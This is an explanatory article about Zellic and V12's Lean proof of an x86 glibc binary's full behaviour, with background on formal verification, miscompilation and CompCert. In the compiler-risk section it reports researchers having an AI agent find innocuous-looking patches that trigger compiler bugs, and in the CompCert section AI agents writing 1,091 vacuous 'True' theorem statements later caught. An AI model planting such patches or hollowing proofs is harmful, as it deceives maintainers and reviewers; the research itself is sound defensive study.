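# The Zellic and V12 proof of an x86 Linux program's behavior from start to exit

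## The announcement and the terms needed to read it

The Zellic and V12 proof is a computer-checked mathematical proof about everything one small Linux program does from start to exit. Zellic, a security firm, published it on 30 October 2026 with V12, which Zellic had launched a year earlier as an AI code auditor. The proof is an example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property in every case the statement covers.

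Malte Leip (2026) announced the proof in a blog post on Zellic's site, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The post claims that the proof is the first of its kind, "to the best of our knowledge", and limits that claim with several technical qualifiers. The program is a 64-bit x86 binary, statically linked against glibc and running under Linux. The underlying model also covers only programs that are single-threaded, meaning they follow one sequence of instructions at a time, and that load at a fixed address in memory.

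A public repository, which Leip calls a research preview, accompanied the post. It contains a formal model of how x86 Linux programs execute, a vocabulary for stating their properties, and proofs of some statements about particular binaries. One proof establishes a security property for a process's entire run, including the library's start-up work, memory allocation, and reading and writing text. The proof depends on several assumptions, one of which specifies the exact processor.

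Leip promised a series of further posts "over the coming weeks". Five weeks later, in early December, searches find no second post and no outside reaction, such as a review, criticism or reuse. Everything known about the result therefore comes from the people who produced it. This matters less for a machine-checked proof than for an experiment, because anyone who doubts the proof can run the checker. But someone still has to read the statement and the model, and there is no sign yet that an outsider has done so.

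The post appeared around the same time as many similar announcements. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several companies announcing AI-assisted proofs about C libraries, hardware designs and graphics-processor code. By mid-November, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thought it was hard to deny that AI had made formal verification mainstream.

### Zellic, V12 and their reasons

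Zellic describes itself as "a smart contract and blockchain security firm". A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls money, so a small mistake can be expensive. Zellic discusses a case in which an unchecked addition corrupted memory in a contract of the trading service 1inch and let a thief take $5 million in March 2025. Zellic's job advertisement *Cryptographer* describes an employee-owned company of more than fifty people, most of whom compete in hacking contests. Zellic's clients include Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux.

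Zellic introduced V12 on 25 September 2025 as an autonomous auditing product for Solidity, a language for smart contracts (Zellic, 2025). *Introducing V12* reported 39 findings from live audits, competitions and deployed code, and warned customers that the tool could not find every bug and did not replace a good human audit. By April 2026, V12's documentation described an agent that audits code in Rust, C++, JavaScript and other languages, writes and runs an attack for each flaw it suspects, and drops the finding if the attack fails. According to The Hacker News (2026), the Zellic and V12 team had also reported a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a local user gain full control of a machine, but the report duplicated an earlier one.

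A working attack proves that a bug exists, but a failed search for attacks doesn't show whether the bug is absent or the search was poor. Leip's stated motive is that security work needs guarantees stronger than "our method failed to find a bug", because advances in AI have increased both the amount of software that needs securing and the confidence people need in it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), on a related project with the company Theorem, points out that AI can now easily find and exploit the many bugs in most software. People need more confidence because attackers are now more likely to find flaws that once would have gone unnoticed for years.

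The project began in mid-September 2026, about six weeks before the first release. Leip gives it three goals: to cover as much important software as possible, to minimise what a reader must take on trust, and to do both with reasonable effort. The first and last goals conflict because the x86 family runs a large share of the world's computers but, as Leip concedes, is notably harder to model than a simpler design such as RISC-V. The plan was to reconcile these goals by combining frontier AI models with expert human guidance.

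### From source code to a running process

A made-up program of six lines is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. It is not the program in Zellic's proof.

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) {
    char name[8];
    fgets(name, 8, stdin);
    printf("Hello, %s", name);
}
```

The program sets aside eight bytes of memory, uses `fgets` to read a line of typed text into them, and prints a greeting. `fgets` keeps at most seven characters because one byte has to mark the end of the text. If the user types "Ada", the program prints "Hello, Ada".

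These six lines are source code, the form in which people write programs. Processors cannot run it directly, so a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Linux binaries use a file format called ELF. Each family of processors has its own instruction set, the instructions it can execute. Most servers and many laptops use x86, phones use ARM, and RISC-V is a newer and simpler alternative. The same source compiles to a different binary for each instruction set, and a proof about one binary does not apply to the others.

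Most of what the program does happens outside its six lines, in the C library, which contains the code for `fgets` and `printf`. Nearly every C program relies on this library for start-up, memory, text, and input or output. On Linux the usual C library is glibc; musl is a simpler one. Static linking copies the needed library code into the binary, so the process loads nothing from other files. Dynamic linking, which is more common, leaves the library in a separate file that the system loads when the program starts. Zellic and V12 handle only static linking. Statically linked, the greeting program is a file of several hundred kilobytes, nearly all of it glibc, and a proof about the file has to cover whatever part of that code runs.

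The program cannot access the keyboard or screen directly. Instead, it makes requests, called system calls, to the operating system kernel, which controls the hardware. `fgets` uses the system call `read`, `printf` uses `write`, and at the end `exit_group` ends the process (a running program with its own memory). The results of system calls vary. For example, `read` may return the whole line, part of it, an error, or an indication that the input has ended. A run is one complete possible execution of the program, for one choice of inputs and system call results.

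### Tests and proofs

Suppose a tester tries the greeting program on "Ada", then on "Grace", then on a name of forty letters. The program returns the first two in full and cuts the third to seven letters, as intended. The tester might reasonably stop testing there.

The program still has a bug. If the input ends before any character arrives, for instance because another program feeds it an empty file, `fgets` stores nothing. `printf` then prints the bytes that were already in those eight places, and any after them, until it reaches a zero. Those bytes are left over from earlier work, and in a larger program they could be part of a password.

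A tester who tries an empty file catches this at once, but the tester has to think of trying one. Testing every possible input instead is impractical. The first seven bytes alone have 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 million billion, and a machine trying a million of them every second would need more than two thousand years, even without varying the kernel's responses. Nethermind's *Formal Verification* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's general point from 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent.

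A proof reasons about all inputs at once. It starts from "let the input be any sequence of bytes" and follows the instructions, splitting into cases only where the program's behaviour differs. For the greeting program, a few cases cover those 72 million billion inputs: no input, a short line, a long line and a failed `read`. Someone trying to prove that the program prints only its greeting and characters the user typed would get stuck on the case with no input, where the claim is false. The software's owner can treat that failure as a bug report. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls the "galling experience" of working for hours on a goal and then discovering that it is not true.

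If the proof holds, the gain is large but precisely limited. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *AlphaProof Code* that a proof rules out every bug or attack that would violate the properties somebody wrote down. It establishes nothing about other properties.

A long case analysis on paper would be as easy to get wrong as the program. So people write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program with a precise language for definitions, statements and proofs. Zellic and V12 used Lean; another widely used one is Rocq, known until recently as Coq. A small core inside the assistant checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails to follow. (The core also goes by the name "kernel", and has nothing to do with the Linux kernel.)

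Because the core checks the proof, it matters little who wrote it or how ugly it is. Langley says that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. He adds two practical reservations, neither of which gives a reader of the theorem a reason to read the proof. Somebody has to repair the proof whenever the code changes, and a sufficiently complicated proof can make the checker use vast amounts of memory.

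The method was rare because it took so much labour. Langley cites the retrospective on seL4, a small operating system kernel and a classic success of the field. Its engineers spent about ten times as long on proving as on designing and implementing, and ended with more than twenty times as many lines of proof as of C. Language models can now do much of that work, and the checker rejects their mistaken proofs. The research preview took six weeks, which isn't directly comparable with seL4, a much larger undertaking, but few teams would have tried to do the proof for an x86 glibc binary by hand in that time.

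### Specifications and the trusted base

A program's specification is the formal statement of what the program must do, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, it would be false to claim that every run of a repaired greeting program prints "Hello, " followed by at most the first seven bytes of the input. The kernel can refuse the `write`, such as when the output goes to a full disk, and then the process may print nothing. The specification must either allow for such runs or exclude them by an assumption. Each exclusion makes the theorem easier to prove but less informative.

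A specification can also be true but leave out the property that matters. The original program satisfies "`fgets` never stores anything past the end of `name`" despite its bug. The programmer could prove this in Lean and call the program formally verified, and it could still print a stranger's leftover data. Keles complains of roughly this problem, that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

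Lean has no access to a processor, so the proof relies on an execution model, a formal description of how each instruction and system call changes the state of the process. If the model describes even one instruction incorrectly, the theorem still holds for the model but may not hold for the real machine. The specification, execution model and proof checker all belong to the trusted base, which is everything the proof does not check but that must be correct for it to apply to the real program.

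Leip's case for the approach depends on this base being small. Experts check the proof checker and the execution model once, and every later proof reuses them. Each new program adds only its own specification to the material people must review, and the specification is much shorter than the proof. Reviewers, whose time is scarce, can then read a small amount of text however long the proofs become. The argument is sound if the base is small and someone competent reads it.

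### What the claim to be first covers

Researchers had already proved properties of x86 machine code, including programs that make system calls. *Simulation and Formal Verification of x86 Machine-Code Programs that make System Calls* (Goel, Hunt and colleagues, 2014) added system calls to a formal model of the x86 instructions available to ordinary programs, using the theorem prover ACL2. Lean has also been used to model x86. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes Kraken, a model of 64-bit x86 that developers began after a workshop in December 2025, for verifying sequential code that computes with common registers and memory. Eight days before Leip's post, Anthropic published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, for RISC-V and musl.

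Leip therefore claims novelty for the combination of x86, glibc, and a proof that covers the process from start to exit. Glibc does a good deal of work before a program's own first line and some more after its last, and a proof about one function inside a program doesn't have to cover any of it. Nobody appears to have come forward with an earlier proof that meets every qualifier, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, since nobody outside appears to have discussed the result at all.

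## Why the proof is about machine code and not source code

Formal verification usually deals with source code, which still has the programmer's variables, types and loops. Zellic and V12 worked on the binary instead, and Leip gives three reasons. A proof about source code depends on the compiler being correct and on a formal model of the programming language, which Leip considers more complicated than a model of the machine. Also, one model of the machine works for programs in every language. Leip concedes that each proof becomes larger, and considers the binary level better only if such proofs are feasible in practice.

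### What a source-level proof takes on trust

Suppose a programmer fixes the greeting program so that it never prints leftover memory, and proves this about the C code. Even though the proof is valid, the binary could still print leftover memory if the compiler produces wrong instructions without reporting a problem, which is called a miscompilation. A proof about the binary starts from the finished instructions, so no such proof is possible if a miscompilation has broken the property.

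The programmer also needs a mathematical definition of C that fixes the effect of every statement. C has such definitions, but many languages don't. Python has no precise written definition, and in practice its standard interpreter, CPython, defines the language. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy the interpreter's functions into Lean. After 613,318 lines, including proofs, they had covered 16% of the interpreter. Operating systems often mix several languages that lack formal definitions. Tahat, Joshi and colleagues, in *Scalable Translation Validation of Unverified Legacy OS Code*, worked on ARM binaries to avoid defining each language.

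At the binary level, the programmer's choice of language no longer matters. IsaBIL, a 2025 framework by Griffin, Dongol and Raad, handles binaries from C, C++ and Rust, even when the source code is unavailable. Hamlen, Fisher and Lundquist note in *Source-free, Machine-checked Validation of Native Code in Coq* (2019) that some code never had a source in the usual sense, such as hand-written assembly (machine instructions in readable form) and binaries modified by a tool after compilation.

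The claim that the binary level needs a simpler model is most convincing for Rust or Python. It is less obvious for C on x86, because usable definitions of C exist and x86 is an unusually complicated instruction set. But Zellic's proof covers the whole process, including glibc's start-up code, which compares strings with a hand-optimised assembly routine on the processor in the proof. A C-level proof of the same process would therefore need a model of x86 as well as C.

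### How much compilers get wrong

Good recent evidence of how much risk the compiler adds comes from zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs). A zkVM runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the run was correct, so others can trust the output without repeating the work. Blockchains use zkVMs heavily, and one of them, SP1, secures more than $17 billion. The certificate covers the binary, so a miscompiled program gets a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

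*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) collects known bugs in the Rust compiler and in LLVM, the toolkit the Rust compiler uses to generate machine code. Between July 2024 and September 2026, LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations that could plausibly affect Rust programs. Most of the bug reports showed the error only in LLVM's internal language, so Tan and colleagues gave an AI agent up to four hours per bug to build the compiler with and without the fix and write a Rust program whose output differed between the two. The agent succeeded for 60 of the 124 bugs. Another 28 from the Rust project's own records brought the collection to 88.

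Of the 88 compiler bugs, 48 led to a wrong output on SP1 and 46 on a second zkVM, Jolt. When a bug had no effect, it was usually because the program never reached the faulty part of the compiler. These zkVMs use a small RISC-V instruction set, and some bugs need vector or floating-point instructions that it lacks. Tan and colleagues conclude that fewer compiler bugs affect zkVMs than ordinary machines, so an x86 program is probably more exposed.

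In one example, an image editor for SP1, correct source code becomes wrong machine code. The editor takes a signed photo, applies a list of edits and certifies the result. An AI agent wrote a patch that uses a fast routine for small brightness changes and an existing library for the others. Each brightness change is an 8-bit number from −128 to 127. To choose a routine, the patch flips the sign of any number above 16, negates the result, and uses the library if this gives back the original number.

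| Brightness change | After the possible flip | Negated | Same as the original? | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −40 | 40 | yes | library |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | no | fast |
| −5 | −5 | 5 | no | fast |
| −128 | −128 | −128 | yes | library |

The last row looks odd because 128 does not fit into a signed 8-bit integer, so negating −128 wraps around to −128. The Rust code handles this correctly. LLVM, however, rewrites the calculation and keeps a marker indicating that the negation never wraps around. The marker was correct for the original negation, which applied only to numbers above 16, but it is wrong for the rewritten version. The comparison therefore comes out false for −128, and the binary takes the fast routine. That routine cannot represent 128 either, so it falls back to 0 and leaves the picture unchanged. The editor then outputs the original photo with a valid certificate that it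 is the darkened one. The LLVM version in SP1's official version 4 tools has this bug. It would be possible to prove the Rust code correct, but a proof about the binary would fail at −128.

Programs seldom contain such code by accident. Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with the faulty and the repaired version of each compiler. Of the 552 combinations they could build, 447 gave identical binaries, so the bug could not affect the program on any input. Another nine pairs differed only in layout. The remaining 96 pairs behaved the same on every input tested, but the researchers tested at most 83 inputs per program.

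But an attacker can add such code on purpose. Tan and colleagues asked an agent to search 20 projects for patches that look like ordinary improvements and leave the source correct, but trigger a known compiler bug. The agent found 12 in 11 of the projects, for about $40 per project. Four of them led to a wrong output, including one that made an Ethereum client reject a valid block, and eight made the program fail on a valid input. Seven of the 12 used the same bug, and the agent could read reports of its earlier successes, so the count is a poor guide to how many compiler bugs are exploitable. The researchers didn't submit any of the patches, so nobody knows how many a maintainer would have accepted.

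For most software, then, the compiler is a small part of the risk, and a proof about the source code would remove most of it. The case for proving the machine code is much stronger for Zellic's customers, whose programs control money and attract patient attackers. Tan and colleagues suggest defences that take less effort, such as tracking known compiler bugs and building each change with several compilers, but these work poorly against a bug that only the attacker knows about.

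### What the binary level costs

A compiler discards most of what makes a program readable. *Establishing a Refinement Relation between Binaries and Abstract Code* (Verbeek, Bockenek and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a function that creates an array and fills it with zeros. A programmer would think of it as an array, a counter and a loop. In the 30 instructions of the binary, the counter is a single byte at a certain position in memory, the array is an eight-byte number that happens to be an address, and the loop is a conditional jump back to an earlier instruction. Tools can recover the loop, and a proof then confirms that the recovery is correct, but a person had to work out which bytes stood for which variable.

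Verbeek and colleagues applied the method to functions from a security library in the Firefox browser. They managed about 1,000 lines of x86-64 machine code per person-month, or about 400 lines of source. At that rate, a program of 100,000 instructions would take one person more than eight years.

AI agents now do most of this work, but the proofs are very long. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel. Like Zellic and V12, they proved a theorem about one exact ELF file, so it doesn't depend on the compiler or the linker, which joins compiled pieces into a single file. The kernel has 6,657 lines of source, which compile to 8,725 instructions, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. That is 240 lines of proof per line of source, compared with more than 20 for seL4. Working at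 the binary level is only part of the reason, since xv6 also runs on several processor cores at once and the proof covers the hardware in great detail. Reviewers can still skip nearly all of such a proof. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' work on the messaging service Signal, the proof has 6.5 million lines, but people must trust only about 26,000 lines.

The theorem holds for one exact file. Rebuilding the program after changing a line of source, updating glibc or switching to a newer compiler usually produces a different file, which the theorem doesn't cover. Even one extra instruction can move everything after it to new addresses, and any proof step that mentions the old addresses may then fail. The processor model and most of the specification can be reused, but someone has to repair the proof and run the checker again.

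In the zkVM study, swapping one compiler for another that differed by a single bug fix changed the binary in 105 of 552 cases (19%), which gives a rough idea of how often a rebuild changes the file. A normal compiler update contains far more than one fix. Every release still requires some proof work. Langley suspects that, with enough automation, people may no longer need to structure their proofs so carefully for later repair, and that may well be true of small changes. This work is most awkward for an urgent security fix, when the owner has to choose between waiting for the new proof and releasing a binary without one.

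### Verified compilers

The main alternative is to prove properties of the source code and compile it with a compiler that has itself been proved correct. The best-known such compiler is CompCert, an optimising C compiler verified in Rocq. Its first version took about three person-years, spread over five years.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, write the guarantee as a formula. Leaving out one parameter, it reads as follows for every C program *p* and every assembly program *a*:

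compile(*p*) = OK(*a*) ⟹ BackwardSim(*C*(*p*), *A*(*a*))

Here *C*(*p*) is the formal meaning of the C program and *A*(*a*) is that of the assembly program. BackwardSim (backward simulation) means that the C program could also have done anything an observer could see the assembly program do. So if the repaired greeting program never prints leftover memory according to the definition of C, the assembly program never prints it either.

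The formula guarantees nothing if compilation fails with an error. It also makes an exception for undefined behaviour, which means operations to which C assigns no meaning, such as writing past the end of an array. Once the C program performs such an operation, the assembly program may do things that the source never specified. Anyone using the guarantee must therefore first prove that the source contains no undefined behaviour.

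The guarantee also does not cover the binary. It begins after the compiler has parsed the C text and ends with an internal representation of the assembly program. Ordinary unverified tools then turn that representation into a file and link it with libraries. The theorem assumes how code outside the program behaves when the program calls it. In the greeting program, `fgets` and `printf` would be such code, so the guarantee would leave out nearly everything the process executes.

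Speed is another drawback. zkSecurity quotes figures from CompCert's website showing that programs compiled with CompCert run about 10%, 15% and 20% slower, at three increasing levels of optimisation, than those compiled with GCC 4, an old release of a widely used C compiler. zkSecurity thinks the approach works but finds the slowdown unacceptable for zkVMs.

Wang and colleagues moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many AI coding agents in parallel. The expert gave technical direction in three of 1,071 interactions with the agents. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list, and the new compiler produces working x86-64 programs for Linux.

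The agents translated definitions and theorem statements first and left most proofs for later. When other agents compared the translation with the original, they found 1,091 theorem statements that consisted only of "True", which is trivial to prove. The files had compiled and Lean would have accepted the proofs, so the mistake could have spoiled the result. The agents repaired the statements before the main proof work began. Wang and colleagues have no proof that the two versions of CompCert agree, but they compared them on 18,807 programs and found identical intermediate code at all nine stages they checked.

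The port may also weaken the objection about speed. After OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on the Lean version for 24 hours, programs compiled with that version took 11.7% less time than those from the original CompCert on 29 small tests, and 6.9% less on ten inputs from a standard benchmark. The correctness theorem still held. The same effort on the Rocq version reduced the times by 2.3% and 2.2%, though a single attempt with each version isn't enough to show that Lean caused the difference.

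Translation validation is a compromise between a verified compiler and a direct proof about the binary. It checks that one compilation was correct, without proving the compiler correct in general. Verbeek and colleagues describe how Sewell and others used it to show that seL4's ARM machine code matches its C source, so people could prove properties of the C and obtain a theorem about the machine code. The method needs the source, a formal definition of its language and a new check after each rebuild. Tan and colleagues recommend it for zkVM programs, which developers seldom rebuild. They also point out that Rust, the language of most such programs, has no verified compiler.

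### When each route is better

Proving the source code and compiling it with a verified compiler suits a team that writes its own C, changes it often and can accept somewhat slower programs. The team can rebuild without redoing its proofs, and has to repair them only where the source has changed. Proving the binary directly suits a security-critical file that rarely changes, especially if the source is missing, mixes several languages or includes assembly. It also suits an outside auditor, who may not be able to choose the owner's compiler.

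Zellic audits other people's software and wanted a theorem about a whole process, including glibc. CompCert could not provide one because its guarantee covers neither hand-written assembly nor the linked file, so Zellic had little choice but to work on the binary. A company that maintains ordinary C code and releases a new version every week is probably still better off proving properties of its source code, at least until repairing a binary proof becomes routine.

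## Modelling an x86 processor and a Linux process in Lean

Zellic and V12's theorem is about an execution model, which has to define the state of a process at any moment, how a single instruction changes it, and what counts as a complete run. Leip describes a Lean model of 64-bit x86 userspace, the part of the machine that Linux makes available to ordinary programs. The simplified rules that follow illustrate the general design that such models share, not Zellic's exact definitions.

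### The state of a process

The state records everything that can affect what the process does next. Part of it is in the processor's registers, a small set of storage locations that instructions use directly. A 64-bit x86 processor has 16 general-purpose registers of 64 bits each, with names such as `rax` and `rsp`. The `rip` register holds the address of the next instruction. The flags are single bits that describe a recent result, such as whether it was zero. Processors with AVX-512, an extension for operating on many values at once, also have 32 vector registers of 512 bits and eight mask registers of 64 bits.

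Memory is a function from addresses to bytes. A second function gives the permissions at each address, which determine whether the process may read, write, or execute the byte there. In the greeting program, `name` occupies eight consecutive addresses that the process may read and write. The program's instructions are at addresses that the process may read and execute but not write.

Linux also keeps information about the process that ordinary instructions cannot access. The model must include the parts that affect later system calls, such as the unread input, the output so far, and the memory ranges the process has obtained. Without a record of the unread input, a second `read` could return the same characters as the first.

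*Formally Verified Big Step Semantics out of x86-64 Binaries* (Roessle, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2019) uses a simpler state with only registers, flags and memory. This is enough for a function that calculates a number, but not for a process that reads its input from Linux.

### Steps and runs

In each step, the model takes the bytes at the address in `rip`, decodes them into an instruction, and applies that instruction's rule to the state. If every rule gives exactly one result, a step is an ordinary function. Roessle and colleagues can then define a run in one line:

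run(*s*) = *s* if *s* is final, and run(step(*s*)) otherwise

For a Linux process, the same state can have several possible next states, because `read` may return different things. A model can handle this with a relation, written *s* → *s′*, which holds if *s′* is a permitted next state after *s*. A run is then a sequence

*s*₀ → *s*₁ → *s*₂ → …

that begins when Linux has loaded the program and continues for as long as there is a next state. The process may exit or crash, or the run may go on forever. A property of the program is a statement about all such sequences.

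On a processor with several cores, a value that one core writes may reach the others late, and the rules for this are difficult. Zellic's restriction to one thread avoids this complication, because only that thread and the kernel change the memory, assuming no other process interferes.

### A comparison and a jump

Suppose a program contains the instruction `cmp al, bl` at address 1000, followed by `jl` at address 1002. Each instruction is two bytes long. `cmp` compares `al` and `bl`, the lowest eight bits of two registers. If `al` is smaller, `jl` ("jump if less") jumps to address 1020, which is 16 bytes past the end of the `jl` instruction.

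`cmp` subtracts the second number from the first, sets flags according to the result, and then discards the result. If *a* and *b* are the two numbers, its rule is:

```
r   = (a − b) mod 256
ZF  = 1 if r = 0, else 0
SF  = 1 if r ≥ 128, else 0
CF  = 1 if a < b as numbers from 0 to 255, else 0
OF  = 1 if a − b is outside −128…127, with a and b
      as numbers from −128 to 127, else 0
rip = rip + 2
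```

The full rule also sets two further flags, PF and AF. The rule for `jl` mentions only flags:

```
rip = rip + 2 + 16   if SF ≠ OF
rip = rip + 2        otherwise
```

Starting with 5 in `al`, 7 in `bl` and 1000 in `rip`, the first step sets SF and CF to 1, the other flags in the rule to 0, and `rip` to 1002. The second step finds that SF and OF differ, and sets `rip` to 1020. Other starting values give other results:

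| `al` | `bl` | r | ZF | SF | CF | OF | `rip` after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 254 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1020 (jump) |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1004 (no jump) |
| −128 | 1 | 127 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1020 (jump) |
| 100 | −100 | 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1004 (no jump) |

In the last two rows, the subtraction wraps around. The true difference between −128 and 1 is −129, which does not fit in eight bits, so the result becomes 127 and SF has the wrong value for the comparison. OF is set when this happens, so `jl` needs both flags.

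A proof replaces the numbers with variables and must show that, for all *a* and *b* from −128 to 127, SF ≠ OF exactly when *a* < *b*. Once Lean has checked this lemma, a proof about any 8-bit comparison followed by `jl` can use it instead of reasoning about the flags. Large proofs need many such lemmas. Roessle and colleagues wrote about 330, in roughly 10,000 lines, to turn their model's bit operations into ordinary arithmetic and simple statements about memory.

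### Why x86 is harder than RISC-V

RISC-V has no such flags. Its `blt` instruction both compares two registers and branches on the result, so a proof can use *a* < *b* directly. On x86, most arithmetic instructions change flags even if the program never reads them. Hamlen and colleagues give the extreme example of `AAD`, an old 32-bit instruction for decimal arithmetic. It names no registers, but it replaces AL with (AL + 10 × AH) mod 256, sets AH to zero, sets three flags according to the result, and changes three more unpredictably.

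Decoding is also harder. A standard RISC-V instruction is four bytes long, or two in the compressed form, while an x86 instruction can be one to 15 bytes long and begin at any address. Hamlen and colleagues consider a program with `AAD` at address 32 and `RET`, which returns from a function, at address 34. Its bytes in hexadecimal are `D5 0A C3`. The last two bytes, starting at address 33, form a valid `OR` instruction that the programmer never wrote. A proof that this program has some property must show either that execution never reaches address 33 or that the property holds even if it does.

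The rules are irregular enough to mislead people who model them. `movsd` copies a 64-bit number into the lower half of a 128-bit register. It clears the upper half if the number comes from memory, but leaves the upper half unchanged if the number comes from another register. Roessle and colleagues derived the rules for memory from those for registers, and tests on a real processor exposed the error. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues found the same problem when they extended the same source material in *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture* (2019).

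Intel's manual also leaves some results undefined. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, this affects 322 of the 996 instruction names. For example, after the bitwise operation `andn`, the flag PF may become 0 or 1 or keep its old value. One existing tool always set it to 0 and another left it unchanged, and either choice could make a proof wrong for some processors. Dasgupta and colleagues instead allow every value. In the step relation, `andn` then has one next state with PF = 0 and another with PF = 1, and a proof must cover both.

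AVX-512 adds instructions that work on many bytes at once. One of them compares two vectors *x* and *y* byte by byte and puts the results into a mask register:

mask[*i*] = 1 if *x*[*i*] = *y*[*i*], and 0 otherwise

If the vectors begin with "Ada" and "Ann", each followed by the zero byte that ends a string in C, the first four mask bits are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The position of the first 0 shows where the names differ. Programs that use such instructions are often complicated. They may load a whole vector when only four bytes belong to the string, so a proof has to show that the process has permission to read the rest, or that the code avoids the load.

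The C function `strcmp`, which compares two strings, illustrates the difference. Hamlen and colleagues proved a glibc version for 32-bit x86 that has 15 instructions and compares one byte at a time. The proof took an expert about an hour. Leip reports that the AVX-512 version in Zellic's proof has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps and 12 places where it returns. Musl's version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions, four jumps and one return. Hamlen and colleagues found that heavy optimisation added more difficulty to proofs than the complexity of the instruction set did, which suggests that glibc is at least as large an obstacle as x86.

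### System calls

The `syscall` instruction passes control to the Linux kernel. A model of an ordinary program can leave out the kernel's own instructions and specify only how the program's state may have changed by the time the process resumes.

For `read`, the process first puts the number of the system call into `rax`, the source of the input into `rdi`, an address *p* into `rsi`, and the largest number of bytes it will accept, *n*, into `rdx`. A simple rule then permits two kinds of next state:

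- The kernel copies the next *k* bytes of input to memory starting at *p*, for some *k* from 0 to *n*, and puts *k* into `rax`. If *n* is positive, *k* = 0 means that the input has ended.
- The kernel reports an error by putting a negative number into `rax`, and leaves the memory at *p* unchanged.

If *n* is 3 and the input is unknown, successful calls alone have 1 + 256 + 256² + 256³ = 16,843,009 possible results. As with the greeting program's inputs, the proof handles them together, here by letting *k* be any number from 0 to 3 and the bytes have any values.

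Goel and colleagues achieved the same with a step function in 2014. Their state includes an environment, which contains the files the program can read and a supply of system call results that the model cannot calculate, such as the number Linux will assign to a newly opened file. Each result is already in the state when the program makes the system call, so each state has only one next state. A theorem about all initial states covers all environments, and therefore every result the kernel is permitted to return.

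Their model can also run programs by passing system calls to the real operating system, but proofs may not use this mode. A real `read` can return "A" on one call and "B" on the next. If the logic treated `read` as a mathematical function, someone could prove that the same expression equals both, and could then prove anything from that contradiction.

It is safer for the rule to permit too much than too little, because if it leaves out a result that Linux can produce, the theorem doesn't cover some real runs. Permitting results that Linux never produces makes the theorem cover impossible runs as well, so it may be harder to prove or even false. People sometimes exclude results on purpose, as Zellic does by assuming that the kernel never refuses certain memory requests.

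### Stuck runs

A run is stuck if it reaches a state with no permitted successor before the process has exited or crashed. This typically happens because the model has no rule for an instruction or a system call, so the run stops where the real process would continue.

Stuck runs can make a theorem look stronger than it is. Suppose a model has a rule for `cmp` but not for `jl`. Every run of the earlier example then stops at address 1002, so the claim "this program never prints a password" is true in that model, whatever the program does after the jump.

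One way to prevent this is to prove that every run finishes. Goel and colleagues' main theorem has this form:

for all *x*: pre(*x*) ⟹ halted(run(*c*, *x*)) and post(*x*, run(*c*, *x*))

Here *x* is an initial state, pre(*x*) represents the assumptions, and *c* is the number of steps the program needs, which depends on the input. By the theorem, the program has halted with a correct result after *c* steps. If the model lacked an instruction that the program executes, the proof would fail.

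Another way is to permit stuck runs only in certain places. Zellic's statement allows a run to get stuck or crash in glibc's start-up code, but limits what the process may do before then, including what it may print. Every run that reaches `main` must end in the specified way.

### Earlier models and how their authors tested them

The ACL2 model of Goel and colleagues covered 121 instructions in 2014 and took several person-years to build. They worked from Intel's manuals, and where these were ambiguous they ran tests or asked processor architects. To check the model, they ran programs on both it and a real processor and compared the registers and memory. One of these programs, which solves logic puzzles, executed 9,142,833,444 instructions with no differences. This is strong evidence for the instructions that compilers commonly use, but much weaker for rare instructions and unusual values.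 For system calls, they relied partly on code review.

They used the model to verify a 50-instruction program that counts the characters, words and lines in its input. They proved that, for any input containing the end marker "#", the correct counts are in the expected places in memory when the program halts. They also proved that the program writes only to the stack, the area of memory for local variables. The work took about 8,000 lines of ACL2, at least half of which ACL2 generated.

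Other developers have since extended the model. Sohail and Hunt (2025), in *Updates on the Linux Capable ACL2 x86 Model*, report that it can start a slightly modified Linux and run the GCC compiler inside it. The model covers most integer instructions and parts of the vector extensions, and a new tool generates tests from Intel's database of instructions. But running GCC in the model is a test, not a proof, and they describe the programs verified with the model as still largely simple.

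Two models from 2019 obtained many of their rules automatically. Both build on Strata, a system that learns what an instruction does by searching for a sequence of instructions whose behavior is already known and that produces the same results on a real processor. Researchers measure the coverage of such models by counting variants, which are instructions with a particular type and size of operand. For example, comparing two 8-bit registers and comparing a 32-bit register with a number in memory are different variants.

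Dasgupta and colleagues took about 60% of their rules from Strata and wrote the rest by hand from Intel's manual of about 3,000 pages. Their model covers 3,155 instruction variants and is written in K, a framework that derives tools such as interpreters and provers from a formal definition of a language. They tested every rule on two Intel processors, using more than 7,000 inputs, and then ran 1,548 programs from GCC's test collection and compared the state after each instruction. The states matched for all the programs, although the programs used only about 30% of the variants. The tests also revealed errors in Intel's manual, which Intel acknowledged. Dasgupta and colleagues report one remaining fault in their own model, an operation that rounds twice where it should round once.

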